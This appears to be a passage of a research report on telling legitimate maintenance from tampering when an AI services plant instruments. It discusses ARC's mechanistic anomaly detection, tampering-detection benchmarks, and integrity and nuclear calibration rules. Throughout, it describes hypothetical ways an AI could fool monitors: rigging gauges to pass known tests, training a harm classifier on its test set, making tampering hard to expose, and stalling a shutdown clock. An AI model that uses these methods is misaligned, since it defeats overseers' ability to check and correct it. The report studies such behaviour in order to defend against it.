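Franklin's reply still works if someone else chooses and applies the substitute signal. If the AI knows the test pressures, it can program a gauge to read correctly at exactly 5.0 and 10.0 bar and too low at every other pressure. The technician can make this harder by choosing pressures at random on the day of the test and leaving the gauge in its usual place.

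Regnault's test is not enough by itself, because an AI that adjusts all the gauges can make them agree on a wrong value. His comparison was informative because the thermometers' maker could not simply reset them to match at every temperature.

Repeated adjustments can make the error worse. Suppose the AI may set a gauge to within 0.1 bar of the working standard, and may later reset the standard to within 0.1 bar of the gauge. Each step is within tolerance, but after three rounds the standard can be wrong by 0.6 bar. The plant can prevent this by always setting the standard against the piston and weights, whose value doesn't depend on the gauges.

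Tal's account still applies if the model includes the AI as a possible source of error. An ordinary model of a gauge covers temperature, wear and noise, but not a technician who prefers low readings. JCGM warns metrologists against omitting sources that contribute meaningfully to the uncertainty, and against ignoring dependencies between inputs without justification. An AI with a stake in the readings is such a source, and it can create dependencies by giving every gauge it services the same error. Its contribution is hard to quantify, however, because an AI may behave well in tests and differently in use.

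### Three notions of truth

The definition appears to rely on truth, but that word can mean three different things here.

The true pressure is a variable X in the world model, and the formula compares the readings with X in each possible state. A verifier can treat X like any other variable, so stating the definition requires no theory of truth.

This approach treats a reading as true if it agrees with a reference standard. A technician can't observe the true pressure X directly, so she compares the instrument's reading with the pressure on the standard's label. A specification can express this comparison formally if the world model limits how far the pressure supplied by the standard may differ from the label, and describes how the AI can and can't affect that difference.

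The guarantee is useful only if X behaves like the pressure in the actual steel tank and the reference standard behaves as modeled. A proof can't establish either condition because it concerns only the model. Comparing the standard with other standards provides evidence, but interpreting each comparison requires another model.

Stating the definition therefore requires the variable X, and applying it requires a reference standard. The correspondence between X and the tank's true pressure remains unformalized. The requirement that the tank stay at or below 10.0 bar relies on the same correspondence, since it protects nobody if X isn't the tank's pressure. Anyone who accepts that requirement as formal can't reject this definition of maintenance merely because it refers to the true pressure.

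A convention can remove the gap between a reference standard and the true value when it defines a unit of measurement. OIML's 2012 edition lists the international prototype of the kilogram as a standard chosen by convention. Until 2019 its mass was one kilogram by definition, so nobody could discover that it was slightly heavier or lighter. A convention can't do the same for the pressure in a tank, because a tank at 10.6 bar is less safe than one at 10.0 bar whatever the convention.

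The designers' intent still matters when they choose what to measure. OIML defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", whereas the previous edition had "particular quantity subject to measurement". Under the older wording, one could argue that the camera in case E accurately measures the photograph. Under the newer wording, it matters that the designers installed the camera to observe the valve. They still have to specify the quantity, the tolerance and the range, but they don't have to consider the internal parameters of every new instrument.

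### Instruments without a standard

If the instrument is a classifier that flags harmful outputs from an AI system, there is no reference standard for harm equivalent to the piston and weights. According to OIML, measurement doesn't apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" looks like a nominal property.

OIML allows for ordinal quantities, which are defined by a conventional procedure and can be ranked but not added. One of its examples is a person's level of abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. If trained raters grade outputs according to written guidelines, their grades arguably measure harm as an ordinal quantity. Retraining the classifier would then be maintenance if the retrained classifier matched the raters' grades within stated error rates.

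These grades are a weaker reference than the piston. If two careful raters disagree on 10% of outputs, no classifier can match both on more than 90%. OIML defines definitional uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in a quantity's definition, and describes it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. More detailed guidelines could reduce the raters' disagreement, but writing them means deciding what counts as harm, which again depends on the designers' intent.

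A set of graded outputs also covers only some kinds of harm. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful outputs, none of which is a program with hidden destructive code. An AI could retrain the classifier so that it still catches 95 of the 100 but misses every such program, and the classifier would pass. The gauge that never displays more than 10.0 had a similar fault, but a technician knows that higher pressures exist and can test the gauge at one of them. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an output can be harmful. If the AI has seen the test set, it can also train the classifier to give the right answers on exactly those outputs.

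For some outputs there is a test much like the one for Collins's laser. For example, engineers can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and see whether it deletes files. Misleading advice or slow manipulation is harder to check, because competent people may disagree about whether an output is harmful. Engineers would then need a good classifier to settle which outputs are harmful, but they would have to know that already to tell whether a classifier is good.

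## Tampering as a different cause of the same reading

Engineers who check a classifier for harmful outputs have no equivalent of the piston and weights, but they can usually collect some outputs simple enough that everyone agrees about them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a way to detect tampering that starts from such easy cases. Its researchers argue that tampering produces a good-looking reading through a different cause than the normal one. A program that could tell the two causes apart could detect tampering without anyone having to define it in advance.

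### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, explained the proposal with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is ARC's name for the problem of getting an AI model to reveal what it has worked out about the world. Cameras watch the diamond, and a machine-learning model, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. People could use the predictor to choose actions after which the diamond still appears on camera, but that criterion would favour faking the picture as much as stopping a robber.

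The proposal has three steps:

1. People collect a trusted data set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. A program looks for an explanation of why the predictor keeps predicting a diamond in these situations. The explanation has to describe the predictor's internal computation, so "it was trained to match reality" is not enough.
3. When the predictor predicts a diamond in a new situation, the program checks whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, people treat the situation as possible tampering.

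Several cameras show a diamond consistently from different angles, and the millions of pixels in its image stay the same over time. Normally this happens because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that the usual explanation would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement.

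Christiano calls the general method mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f(x) be a number that describes some property of the model's output for the input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the same mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Here the input may look perfectly ordinary, as long as the model handles it in an unusual way.

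### A definition without a list of forbidden acts

In the terms used for the plant, the proposal amounts to this definition:

An act is tampering if a good-looking reading afterwards arises for a reason that the explanation of trusted readings doesn't cover.

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano describes the aim as using only the fact that tampering is "weird", meaning that it works differently from whatever normally produces good readings. With this approach, designers don't have to specify each instrument's intended range or list forbidden acts.

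This approach still depends on the truth, because somebody has to establish that the readings in the trusted data were right. In the plant, a technician could do this by comparing the gauges with the piston and weights. The advantage is that she would have to check only the trusted cases, and the explanation would extend the result to new ones.

The definition also depends on the word "explanation", and Christiano says ARC doesn't yet have an adequate account of what an explanation is. ARC is trying to develop one from heuristic arguments. These estimate how a computation behaves without proving it, and new information can overturn them. Until somebody finishes that work, a verifier can't use the definition in a proof.

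We can still see roughly how the definition would treat the plant's eight cases. Suppose the predictor works out the pressure and each gauge's offset before it predicts a reading, and the trusted data come from months when the gauges were accurate and the lens was clean. In case B, the re-zeroed gauge shows 9.8 because the pressure is 9.8, which is the normal reason. In case C, it shows 9.8 because a pressure of 10.4 and an offset of −0.6 add up to 9.8, which is a reason absent from the trusted data. The definition therefore correctly allows B and flags C. It also allows the clean lens in case A and flags the photograph in case E, even if the valve is closed.

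The other verdicts are less useful. The megapascal gauge in case D is flagged because its scale is new, and changing the alarm's threshold to match would only add something else new. In F the alarm is silent because no gauge is connected, so the bench test looks abnormal. In G every corrected gauge passes on its own, and the program would detect a problem only if it were set up to explain the ten-gauge average. The retuned detector in H is silent or sounds for a new reason, so it would be flagged whether or not the owners prefer the new balance of errors.

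### Honest reasons that are rare

A real data set will contain many normal reasons for a good reading, and may also contain some tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore suggests choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases that might be bad. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the good readings counts as plausibly good. The program flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

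Suppose the trusted data contain 10,000 checks in which the alarm was properly silent. In 9,500 of them the pump had kept the pressure steady, in 450 a relief valve had opened, and in 50 a technician had just repaired a gauge by removing its offset. If ε is 1%, the pump and the relief valve form a plausibly good set, because they account for 99.5% of the checks. That set doesn't explain silence after a repair, so the program flags every future repair of this kind. If ε is 0.1%, a set has to cover 99.9% of the checks, so it must include the repairs, and the program doesn't flag them.

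But an ε of 0.1% is justified only if at most 10 of the 10,000 checks involved tampering. In general, a type of repair passes only if people can be sure that tampering was rarer in the trusted data than that repair was. This is hard to satisfy for a repair that a plant does once in five years. ARC expects these false alarms to be mild and manageable. That seems reasonable for a vault whose diamond stays put for a few common reasons, but less so for rare kinds of service.

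### When one explanation covers both

Ramana Kumar, the first author of *REALab*, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that the usual explanation might cover a case where the diamond is gone. He distinguished an explanation about the world, in which there is a diamond and the cameras work, from one about the predictor's circuits. Part of the predictor may behave like a concept of a lasting object in every trusted case without being one. When that part fails in a new situation, the circuits may still produce a picture of a diamond in the usual way, so the program would find nothing unusual.

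Christiano replied that the program flags a new case if any adequate explanation of the trusted cases leaves it out, so it doesn't matter if some other explanation covers both. He also asked for a concrete example of what would be happening in the world and inside the predictor. He couldn't construct one himself and tentatively believed that none exists.

A very simple predictor does provide one, at least for gauges. The example is this report's own. The predictor's only inputs are one gauge's readings and the AI's actions. Whenever the AI turns the screw, it predicts the next reading by subtracting 0.6 from the last one. In the trusted data, every such turn repaired a drifting gauge, as in case B. In case C, the predictor performs the same subtraction and is right again. No choice of explanation can separate the two cases, because the predictor doesn't represent the pressure anywhere.

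Christiano would probably not consider this a serious counterexample. ARC concedes that the problem doesn't seem fixable with a single sensor, since "the normal reason for this reading" could refer to any step between the diamond and the sensor. ARC relies instead on the richer relationships among many sensors. An AI system that deliberately hides a high pressure would presumably also need to represent that pressure somewhere. But the example shows that mechanistic anomaly detection can't overcome the limits on what readings reveal unless the predictor itself contains more than the readings.

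Kumar later complained more generally that nobody could prove the approach wrong. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and Kumar thought the way the proposal used "know" ruled this out. Christiano answered that one can look for cases where a model intuitively knows that two situations differ but no explanation separates them. Once a working method exists, researchers can also try it on models with planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. These tests answer the complaint in principle, but people can't run either one properly until someone defines what counts as an explanation.

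### Prime numbers and their imitators

Even if two mechanisms are different, there may be no efficient way to tell which one produced a result. ARC illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, where a is a random whole number below n. Every prime passes. Almost every other number fails for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560 (561 − 1).

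Someone who used the Fermat test as a definition of "prime" would usually be right. But no real prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so if they asked an AI for such a "prime", its search would eventually return 561, which passes the test. Similarly, an AI that searches for actions leading to good readings may find tampering when the honest solution is harder to reach.

Mathematicians have efficient tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a counterexample to ARC's hope. However, they didn't have these tests until the 1970s, and nobody knows an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of them. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He still considered this high enough to make the question a priority, partly because he knew of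 no clear counterexample.

### New solutions and new instruments

Maintenance poses a harder problem because honest work can also produce the same reading for a new reason. ARC gives three reasons why a diamond might appear safe: nobody tried to steal it, someone tried and a clever defence stopped them, or someone tampered with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, the clever defence is as new as the tampering, and the program may flag both.

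In a series on obstacles in ARC's agenda, a former ARC researcher illustrates this with a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots and a guardian AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but not for the usual reason. The researcher suspects that much more ordinary events, such as a robber using a different type of drill, would also cause false alarms. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a working algorithm to test.

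In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver argued that people typically want new solutions from an AI. For instance, nobody can ask for a new cancer drug that works for the normal reason, because no earlier drug has cured that cancer. Christiano agreed that the patient doesn't have to be healthy for the normal reason, but said the patient should still appear healthy on camera for the normal reason.

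ARC suggests using two sensors to make this distinction. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If a clever defence protects it, both readings can be traced back to the diamond being there. If a robber fakes both readings, their only common cause is the robber's plan. A program could therefore accept new reasons for the diamond's safety as long as the diamond's presence still explains why the two readings agree. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

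In the plant, the same idea would let an AI control the pressure in a new way, because the gauges would still follow the pressure as before. But maintenance often changes the link from the pressure to the reading, the part ARC wants to keep normal. The vibrating gauge derives the pressure from a frequency, and none of the trusted readings were produced that way. The photograph in case E also replaces a familiar link with a new one. Neither new link appears in the trusted data, so the program can't use novelty to decide which one to reject.

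If nobody re-zeroed a gauge during the trusted months, it is unclear whether the first repair counts as maintenance or tampering. In case B, the reading of 9.8 after the adjustment has a familiar cause, which is an accurate gauge on a tank at 9.8 bar. But the reading fell from 10.4 to 9.8 because someone turned the screw, and that cause is new. The classification depends on whether the program has to account for the reading or for the change in it, and ARC's outline doesn't specify which.

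The plant's owners could stage repairs in advance and include them in the trusted data, or test each new type of gauge against the piston and weights and then add its readings. Either would work for the repairs and gauges that people think of. For anything else, the AI would have to wait until the owners extended the data, much as it had to wait for designers to extend an intended range.

### Half-finished tampering

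The former ARC researcher describes another way ARC considered to separate tampering from honest novelty. Removing half the steps from an honest plan to defend the diamond may let the robber steal it, but both cameras will then show an empty vault. If a plan to fake two cameras loses half its steps, one camera may show a diamond while the other doesn't. ARC would therefore use the predictor to find what the sensors would show after various subsets of the AI's planned actions. If any subset makes the sensors contradict each other, the plan contains tampering. Nobody has to carry out the shortened plans, since the predictor only estimates their results.

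Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, also argue that tampering has a structure that might set it apart from other acts, partly because failed attempts can leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, or produces unconvincing fake footage, people will see that something is wrong. A badly executed honest plan is more likely to give consistently bad readings. Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this notion is fully coherent, or that every kind of tampering leaves evidence when it fails.

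The former ARC researcher makes four objections to the test. The first is that nobody has worked out how to carry it out in the form ARC needs. If a plan is written in English, people can delete sentences from it. But an AI's plan may be in a form that people can't read, and ARC would prefer to delete parts of the explanation for why the plan works. It is unclear what that would do. For example, an honest plan works partly because gravity is constant, and nobody can say whether the predicted picture would stay coherent without that part of the explanation.

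There are also too many subsets to check one by one, since a plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion. The researcher worries less about this because a program could probably search for revealing subsets efficiently.

A more awkward case is an AI that hires people or builds another AI to do the tampering. If the instruction is deleted, no tampering happens, and if it stays in, the helpers do all of it, so neither version leaves one camera faked and the other intact.

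The last objection is that the test can flag an honest AI that only defended the instruments. Suppose a robber tries to fake both cameras and the AI protects them. If half of the AI's protective actions are deleted, the robber succeeds with one camera and fails with the other, and the test flags the AI. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that an approach of this kind can't tell successful tampering from successful protection against it.

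Christiano has described another way to defeat the test. An AI could first install a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Removing any of those actions from the plan would then stop the AI, so its tampering would have no half-finished version, even though each step might be ordinary.

### The test applied to two gauges

None of these objections concerns maintenance, so the following test case is this report's own. The pressure in a tank is 9.8 bar, but its two gauges both read 10.4 because they share an offset of 0.6. An honest AI re-zeroes one gauge and then the other. If the second adjustment is deleted from its plan, the gauges read 9.8 and 10.4, so they disagree and the test reports tampering. By contrast, if an AI tampers with a lone gauge, no two instruments disagree at any stage.

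| Act | True pressure | Before | Halfway | After | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of two gauges that read 0.6 too high | 9.8 | 10.4 and 10.4 | 9.8 and 10.4 | 9.8 and 9.8 | Yes |
| Tampering with two accurate gauges | 10.4 | 10.4 and 10.4 | 9.8 and 10.4 | 9.8 and 9.8 | Yes |
| Repair of a lone gauge (case B) | 9.8 | 10.4 | None | 9.8 | No |
| Tampering with a lone gauge (case C) | 10.4 | 10.4 | None | 9.8 | No |

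In these four cases the verdict depends only on the number of gauges, but in other cases the wiring can change it too. If both gauges send their readings through one program, the AI can correct or corrupt both readings with a single edit, so there is no halfway stage.

Gauges that disagree from the start cause a different problem. Suppose the pressure is 9.8 bar and the gauges show 10.4 and 9.8. Re-zeroing the first gauge ends the disagreement, but deleting that action brings it back, so a literal version of the test flags this repair as well. If the program ignored disagreements that existed before the AI acted, the repair would pass. But if the gauges showed the same readings and the pressure were actually 10.4 bar, an AI that adjusted the accurate gauge to match the wrong one would also pass.

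The test is more plausible for the vault because its cameras work at the start and an honest AI has no reason to alter them. A technician starts with instruments that may be wrong and usually has to correct them one at a time, so their readings normally disagree for a while.

### Exposing a state with a short sequence of actions

Under a related proposal, people examine the situation after the AI has acted and call it suspicious if some short sequence of actions, such as an experiment, would reveal that the sensors are misleading. The sequence has to be short because an AI with enough time could tamper with sensors that were working properly and then reveal the tampering, so every situation would count as suspicious.

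Christiano's counterexample is an AI that makes its tampering harder to undo the longer it works. Suppose tampering that takes N steps to undo takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out. If the AI tampers for 200 steps, the tampering can be exposed in 10, so the situation correctly looks suspicious. If it tampers for 1,100 steps, exposing it takes 100. Any tampering takes at least 100 steps under this formula, so producing false signs of tampering in an untouched vault also takes about 100 steps. The heavily altered vault therefore looks about as clean as the untouched one, and would look cleaner with more tampering.

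For a pressure gauge, a short revealing sequence often exists, because a technician can connect the gauge to the piston and weights. Before the repair in case B, this test would expose an error of 0.6, and afterwards none. In case C the order is reversed. The proposal therefore classifies both acts correctly, but only by measuring accuracy against a reference standard. It also flags a gauge that drifted without anyone touching it. An AI could make the check longer by hiding the weights or blocking the gauge's test connection, which is the behaviour Christiano's example describes.

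### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested simplified versions of these ideas on language models. In 2023, Roger and colleagues built four data sets, one of them based on the vault. Each example in the vault data set is a short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". The protector can tamper with these measurements, for example by adding a rock as hard as a diamond or by rewriting the function that reports the shine.

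The training data contained 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements were positive but the diamond was gone, and in another 40% all three were positive and the diamond was there. The researchers trained a small model to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity, without labels showing which untrusted examples involved tampering.

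Roger and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen tampered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best-known method here relies on the idea that failed tampering leaves evidence. It trains a probe to recognize examples in which the measurements contradict each other, and it scored 0.93 on the vault programs. A probe that learned to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones with positive measurements scored 0.91. The paper is inconsistent about how these methods compare with a probe trained with the correct answers. One passage says that no method comes close to that probe, and another says that several almost match it.

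The methods did worse on three other data sets. In stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the contradiction probe did best but scored far below a probe that had the correct answers, which was nearly perfect. The contradiction probe beat the simplest methods by a moderate margin on a task about edited texts, but no new method beat the simplest ones on a task about whether computer programs are correct. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the last two data sets. They also didn't train any AI to evade the probes, which a system with a stake in the readings might learn to do.

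More recent experiments test whether a detector can handle inputs that are new but harmless. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another set, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names like Alice, then had to detect when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions with names they hadn't seen. The experiments didn't involve sensors, but a hard question answered honestly is a reasonable stand-in for a new kind of honest act.

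Detectors given only the trusted questions in advance reached an average AUROC of at most 0.85 on the language model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Giving them the unlabelled test questions as well raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had earlier reported an average of 0.95 for an easier version with only two names, in which a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt said "Alice". Adding more names made the task harder on some data sets.

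Two data sets had an extreme shift that the researchers hadn't intended. The correct answers were almost all "true" for the easy questions and almost all "false" for the hard ones. On science questions with this shift, detectors for Mistral averaged 0.52, barely better than guessing. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 despite a similar shift. So detectors can still work when inputs are new but harmless, though Johnston and colleagues found none that worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

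None of these data sets has a separate category for legitimate servicing of an instrument. The closest match is a group of vault programs in which the diamond is safe and all measurements are positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues kept these programs, which made up half of the generated data, for training but removed them from the evaluation set, reasoning that a detector would be useful whether it responded to missing diamonds or to tampering. The published scores therefore don't measure how often a detector would flag harmless interference. These programs also aren't examples of repairs, because a measurement that would be positive without the diamond is still a bad measurement.

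Roger and colleagues also note that in the vault programs and the stories, innocent actions rarely or never produce contradictory measurements. Contradiction is therefore a good sign of tampering there, but repairing two gauges routinely produces it. To test whether a detector can recognize maintenance, researchers would need pairs of examples like B and C, in which the same adjustment corrects one instrument and corrupts another.

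## Rules about who may service an instrument and how

A plant's owners have to decide who may adjust a gauge long before anyone builds a reliable tampering detector. Banks and nuclear plants settle similar questions by procedure. They lay down the steps for changing an account or an instrument and name the people who may take them. Their practice suggests another definition:

A change to an instrument is maintenance if an authorized party makes or checks it and it follows an approved procedure. Any other change is tampering.

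This definition doesn't depend on how the readings change, so people can apply it without knowing the true pressure or the range the designers intended. They can also apply most of it before the AI touches the gauge, whereas an accuracy check has to come after the adjustment. The difficulty is in the words "approved" and "authorized".

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

The clearest formal source is a set of nine rules that David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, presented in 1987. They thought computer security research had favoured military secrecy over protecting business data from fraud and error. That October, 38 specialists discussed the rules at a workshop. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the results, including Donn Parker and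 Peter Neumann's summary of Clark and Wilson's model.

The model protects "constrained data items", data that people rely on, such as account balances. Users may change these items only through a transformation procedure, a program that somebody has certified to keep valid data valid. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, such a program enters a payment in both accounts or in neither, so the books still balance. An integrity verification procedure checks whether the data are valid at a given moment.

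In the table below, the computer enforces the first four rules, and people have to certify that the system meets the other five.

| Rule | On the plant's gauges |
|---|---|
| Users change trusted data only through approved procedures. | The AI turns the screw only as part of the re-zeroing procedure. |
| Users do only what they have explicit authorization to do. | The AI may re-zero gauge 3 but not gauge 4. |
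| The system confirms each user's identity. | The lock on the gauge opens only for the technician or AI system named on the permit. |
| Only a security officer changes authorizations. | The AI can't add gauge 4 to its own list. |
| Trusted data agree with the real world. | Somebody compares the gauge with the piston and weights. |
| Approved procedures keep valid data valid. | Re-zeroing leaves an accurate gauge accurate. |
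| Different people do different parts of a task. | The AI proposes an adjustment, one technician signs the permit and another checks the result. |
| The system logs every operation, and nobody can alter the log. | The readings before and after go into a record that the AI can't edit. |
| Procedures make untrusted input valid or reject it. | A new gauge enters service only after it passes a check. |

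Parker and Neumann illustrate separation of duty with a company's purchases. One person requests the goods, another issues the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorizes payment, so a fraud needs accomplices. The programmer who wrote the purchasing software may not use it on real orders. In the plant, the same rule would bar the AI from writing the procedures it follows.

The rule that procedures must keep valid data valid already excludes some bad procedures, such as "Turn the screw until the alarm stops", which would spoil an accurate gauge whenever the pressure was high. The rule allows "Apply a known pressure and remove any difference". An AI that followed this procedure in case C would find no difference and leave the screw alone.

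A gauge drifts by itself, whereas an account balance changes only when a program changes it. If the books start out valid and every procedure keeps them valid, they stay valid. In case B, however, the gauge's offset is already 0.6 before anyone starts work, so a guarantee about what happens to valid data does not cover it. The rule on untrusted input fits better. The owners could treat a gauge as untrusted once its last check is too old, and then require the procedure either to restore it or to remove it from service.

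The model still needs a notion of truth, because somebody has to certify that trusted data agree with the real world. One of the workshop's five working groups dealt only with this correspondence. According to Parker and Neumann, the model keeps certification rules to a minimum because certification is generally much harder than enforcement. A computer can block an unauthorized command thousands of times a day, but people need a reference standard to check beforehand whether the re-zeroing procedure works.

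### When the threat model names the attackers

Formal work on attacks can also classify an act without considering its effects. Lanotte and colleagues distinguish honest programs from malicious ones by their syntax. In their language for describing plants, any program may read sensors, send commands to devices such as valves, and exchange messages. The language reserves other constructs for attackers, including one that replaces a sensor's reading. A program is honest if it contains none of these. A class of attacks lists which devices an attacker may interfere with, and in which time slots.

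Lanotte and colleagues give the example of an engine whose controller turns on the cooling when a sensor shows more than 10 degrees. The attacker discards any cooling command sent in one chosen time slot. In the first eight slots, the engine is too cool for the controller to send that command, so the attack has no effect. If the attacker chooses the ninth slot or a later one, the engine can become unsafe four slots after the attack. Lanotte and colleagues call the interference an attack in both cases and treat its harm as a separate matter.

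This works well for an intruder, who should never change readings, but not for an AI technician, because honest programs have no construct for changing what a sensor reports. An AI that re-zeroes a drifting gauge would have to use the attackers' construct, so the model would classify both case B and case C as attacks. Clark and Wilson's rules are more flexible. They attach permission to a combination of user, procedure and data, so whether an adjustment counts as an attack depends on whether there is a permit for it.

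### Calibration rules in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have to service instruments that are protecting a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model rules for this, which bind an operator once they are part of a plant's licence. *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*, whose fifth revision appeared in 2021, defines three kinds of work on a channel. A channel is a sensor together with the devices that turn its signal into a display, an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

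- In a channel check, operators observe how the channel behaves while the plant is running. Where possible, they compare it with independent channels that measure the same quantity.
- In a channel calibration, technicians adjust the output as necessary so that it responds "within the necessary range and accuracy to known values" of that quantity.
- In a channel operational test, they feed in a real or simulated signal as close to the sensor as practicable and confirm that everything after that point works. They also correct the alarm and shutdown thresholds if necessary.

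A channel calibration therefore includes what metrologists call adjustment, and it covers every device that the channel needs to function. The rules make an exception for two common types of temperature sensor. Technicians may assess the sensor's behaviour qualitatively, without removing it, and calibrate only the rest of the channel in the normal way. The approved procedure doesn't require them to compare the sensor with known values, so a technician can follow it exactly and still leave an inaccurate sensor in service.

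The thresholds allow for some inaccuracy. NRC's *RTS Instrumentation* (2004), which explains the rules for the reactor trip system (RTS), describes a threshold that allows for calibration errors, drift between services and harsh conditions during an accident. The plant's alarm could work the same way. If a technician can set a gauge to within 0.1 bar, and its reading may drift down by 0.05 bar a month over the six months between services, it could read 0.4 bar too low. An alarm threshold of 9.6 bar would still catch every pressure above 10.0 bar. The margin covers ordinary drift but not the adjustment in case C, after which the alarm would not sound until the true pressure passed 10.2 bar.

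NRC also limits how long equipment may be unavailable. In its basic form, a limit consists of a condition, a required action and a completion time. In one worked example, operators have 7 days to restore a pump that has stopped working. If they fail, they have 6 hours to bring the reactor to hot standby and 36 hours in total to reach cold shutdown. The clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant no longer meets a requirement. A note can give technicians a stated time for testing before the clock starts, but if the test overruns, the clock starts at that point.

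The time allowed can also depend on what else is working. For example, under the rules on electrical power, if a diesel generator is broken and the backup for equipment that relies on it also fails, the operators have 4 hours from discovering both problems to declare that equipment inoperable. The declaration triggers any further actions the rules require when that equipment is lost. NRC also defines a staggered schedule, in which technicians test one of several channels in each interval. With four gauges and monthly intervals, each gauge is tested every four months, and a faulty test tool spoils only one gauge before the next month's comparison.

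These rules assume that a person decides when the time limit starts. An AI that both ran the plant and decided this could give itself more time by not noticing a fault.

### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens at which times, and it can express a procedure precisely enough for a verifier. Let g be any gauge on the tank. The rule for adjusting it is

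□ ( adjust(g) → permit(g) ∧ recorded(g) ∧ backup(g) ∧ ◇≤60 passed(g) ).

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "implies", ∧ means "and", and ◇≤60 means "at some moment within the next 60 minutes". The other terms have these meanings:

- adjust(g): the AI changes the gauge or its software, or replaces it.
- permit(g): a permit for this gauge is open, and a party other than the AI has signed it.
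- recorded(g): the log contains a reading that the gauge gave after the permit opened and before the adjustment.
- backup(g): a second gauge on the tank is in service.
- passed(g): the gauge passes a check by somebody other than the AI.

A runtime monitor can test the first three requirements immediately and the last one within the hour. The rule needs the deadline because if it required only that the gauge eventually pass a check, no finite record could show a violation.

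The formula has a gap, because the second gauge could fail a minute after the adjustment. Temporal logic has an operator for this. In place of the last two requirements, the owners can write

backup(g) U≤60 passed(g),

which means that the second gauge stays in service until the first one passes its check, and that this happens within 60 minutes.

A verifier could calculate the probability that the AI's policy satisfies the rule in the world model. Lanotte and colleagues do something similar for their engine, using software that simulates many runs (up to 26,492 for one property) to estimate the probability that a property holds in every time slot of a stated period. Checking a property over 1,000 time slots took about 15 minutes on a notebook computer. But such a calculation shows only how likely the simulated AI is to get its permits signed. Whether the signatures show that the work is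 legitimate depends on how the world model describes the people who sign.

### The plant's cases under the rule

In case B the rule works as intended. A technician signs the permit, the log shows 10.4, a second gauge tracks the tank's pressure, and the re-zeroed gauge passes its check. If the AI makes the same repair without a permit, it counts as tampering under the definition, even though the gauge now shows the true pressure. Wiping the lens in case A without a permit also counts as tampering. The owners might prefer a milder name, such as "unauthorized work", but the monitor would still have to raise an alarm, since it can't distinguish a harmless shortcut from a harmful one.

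Case C can meet every requirement except perhaps the last. The technician who signs the permit sees the same reading of 10.4 as in case B, so the verdict depends on whether the check measures accuracy. If the second gauge is accurate, comparing the two gauges shows 9.8 against 10.4, and the adjustment fails. A comparison with a reference standard would also expose it. But if the check only confirms that the screw is tight and the form is complete, C passes as maintenance.

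The replacement gauge in case D passes a check of the gauge alone, but it fails a check like the NRC's channel calibration, which would also include the alarm. A permit that allowed only the same model of gauge would prevent the mistake earlier, but it would also exclude better gauges until somebody approved them.

The bench test in case F doesn't adjust anything, so the formula doesn't apply to it, even if the plant has only one gauge. The owners need a second formula:

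□ ( offline(g) → permit(g) ∧ backup(g) ∧ ◇≤60 online(g) ).

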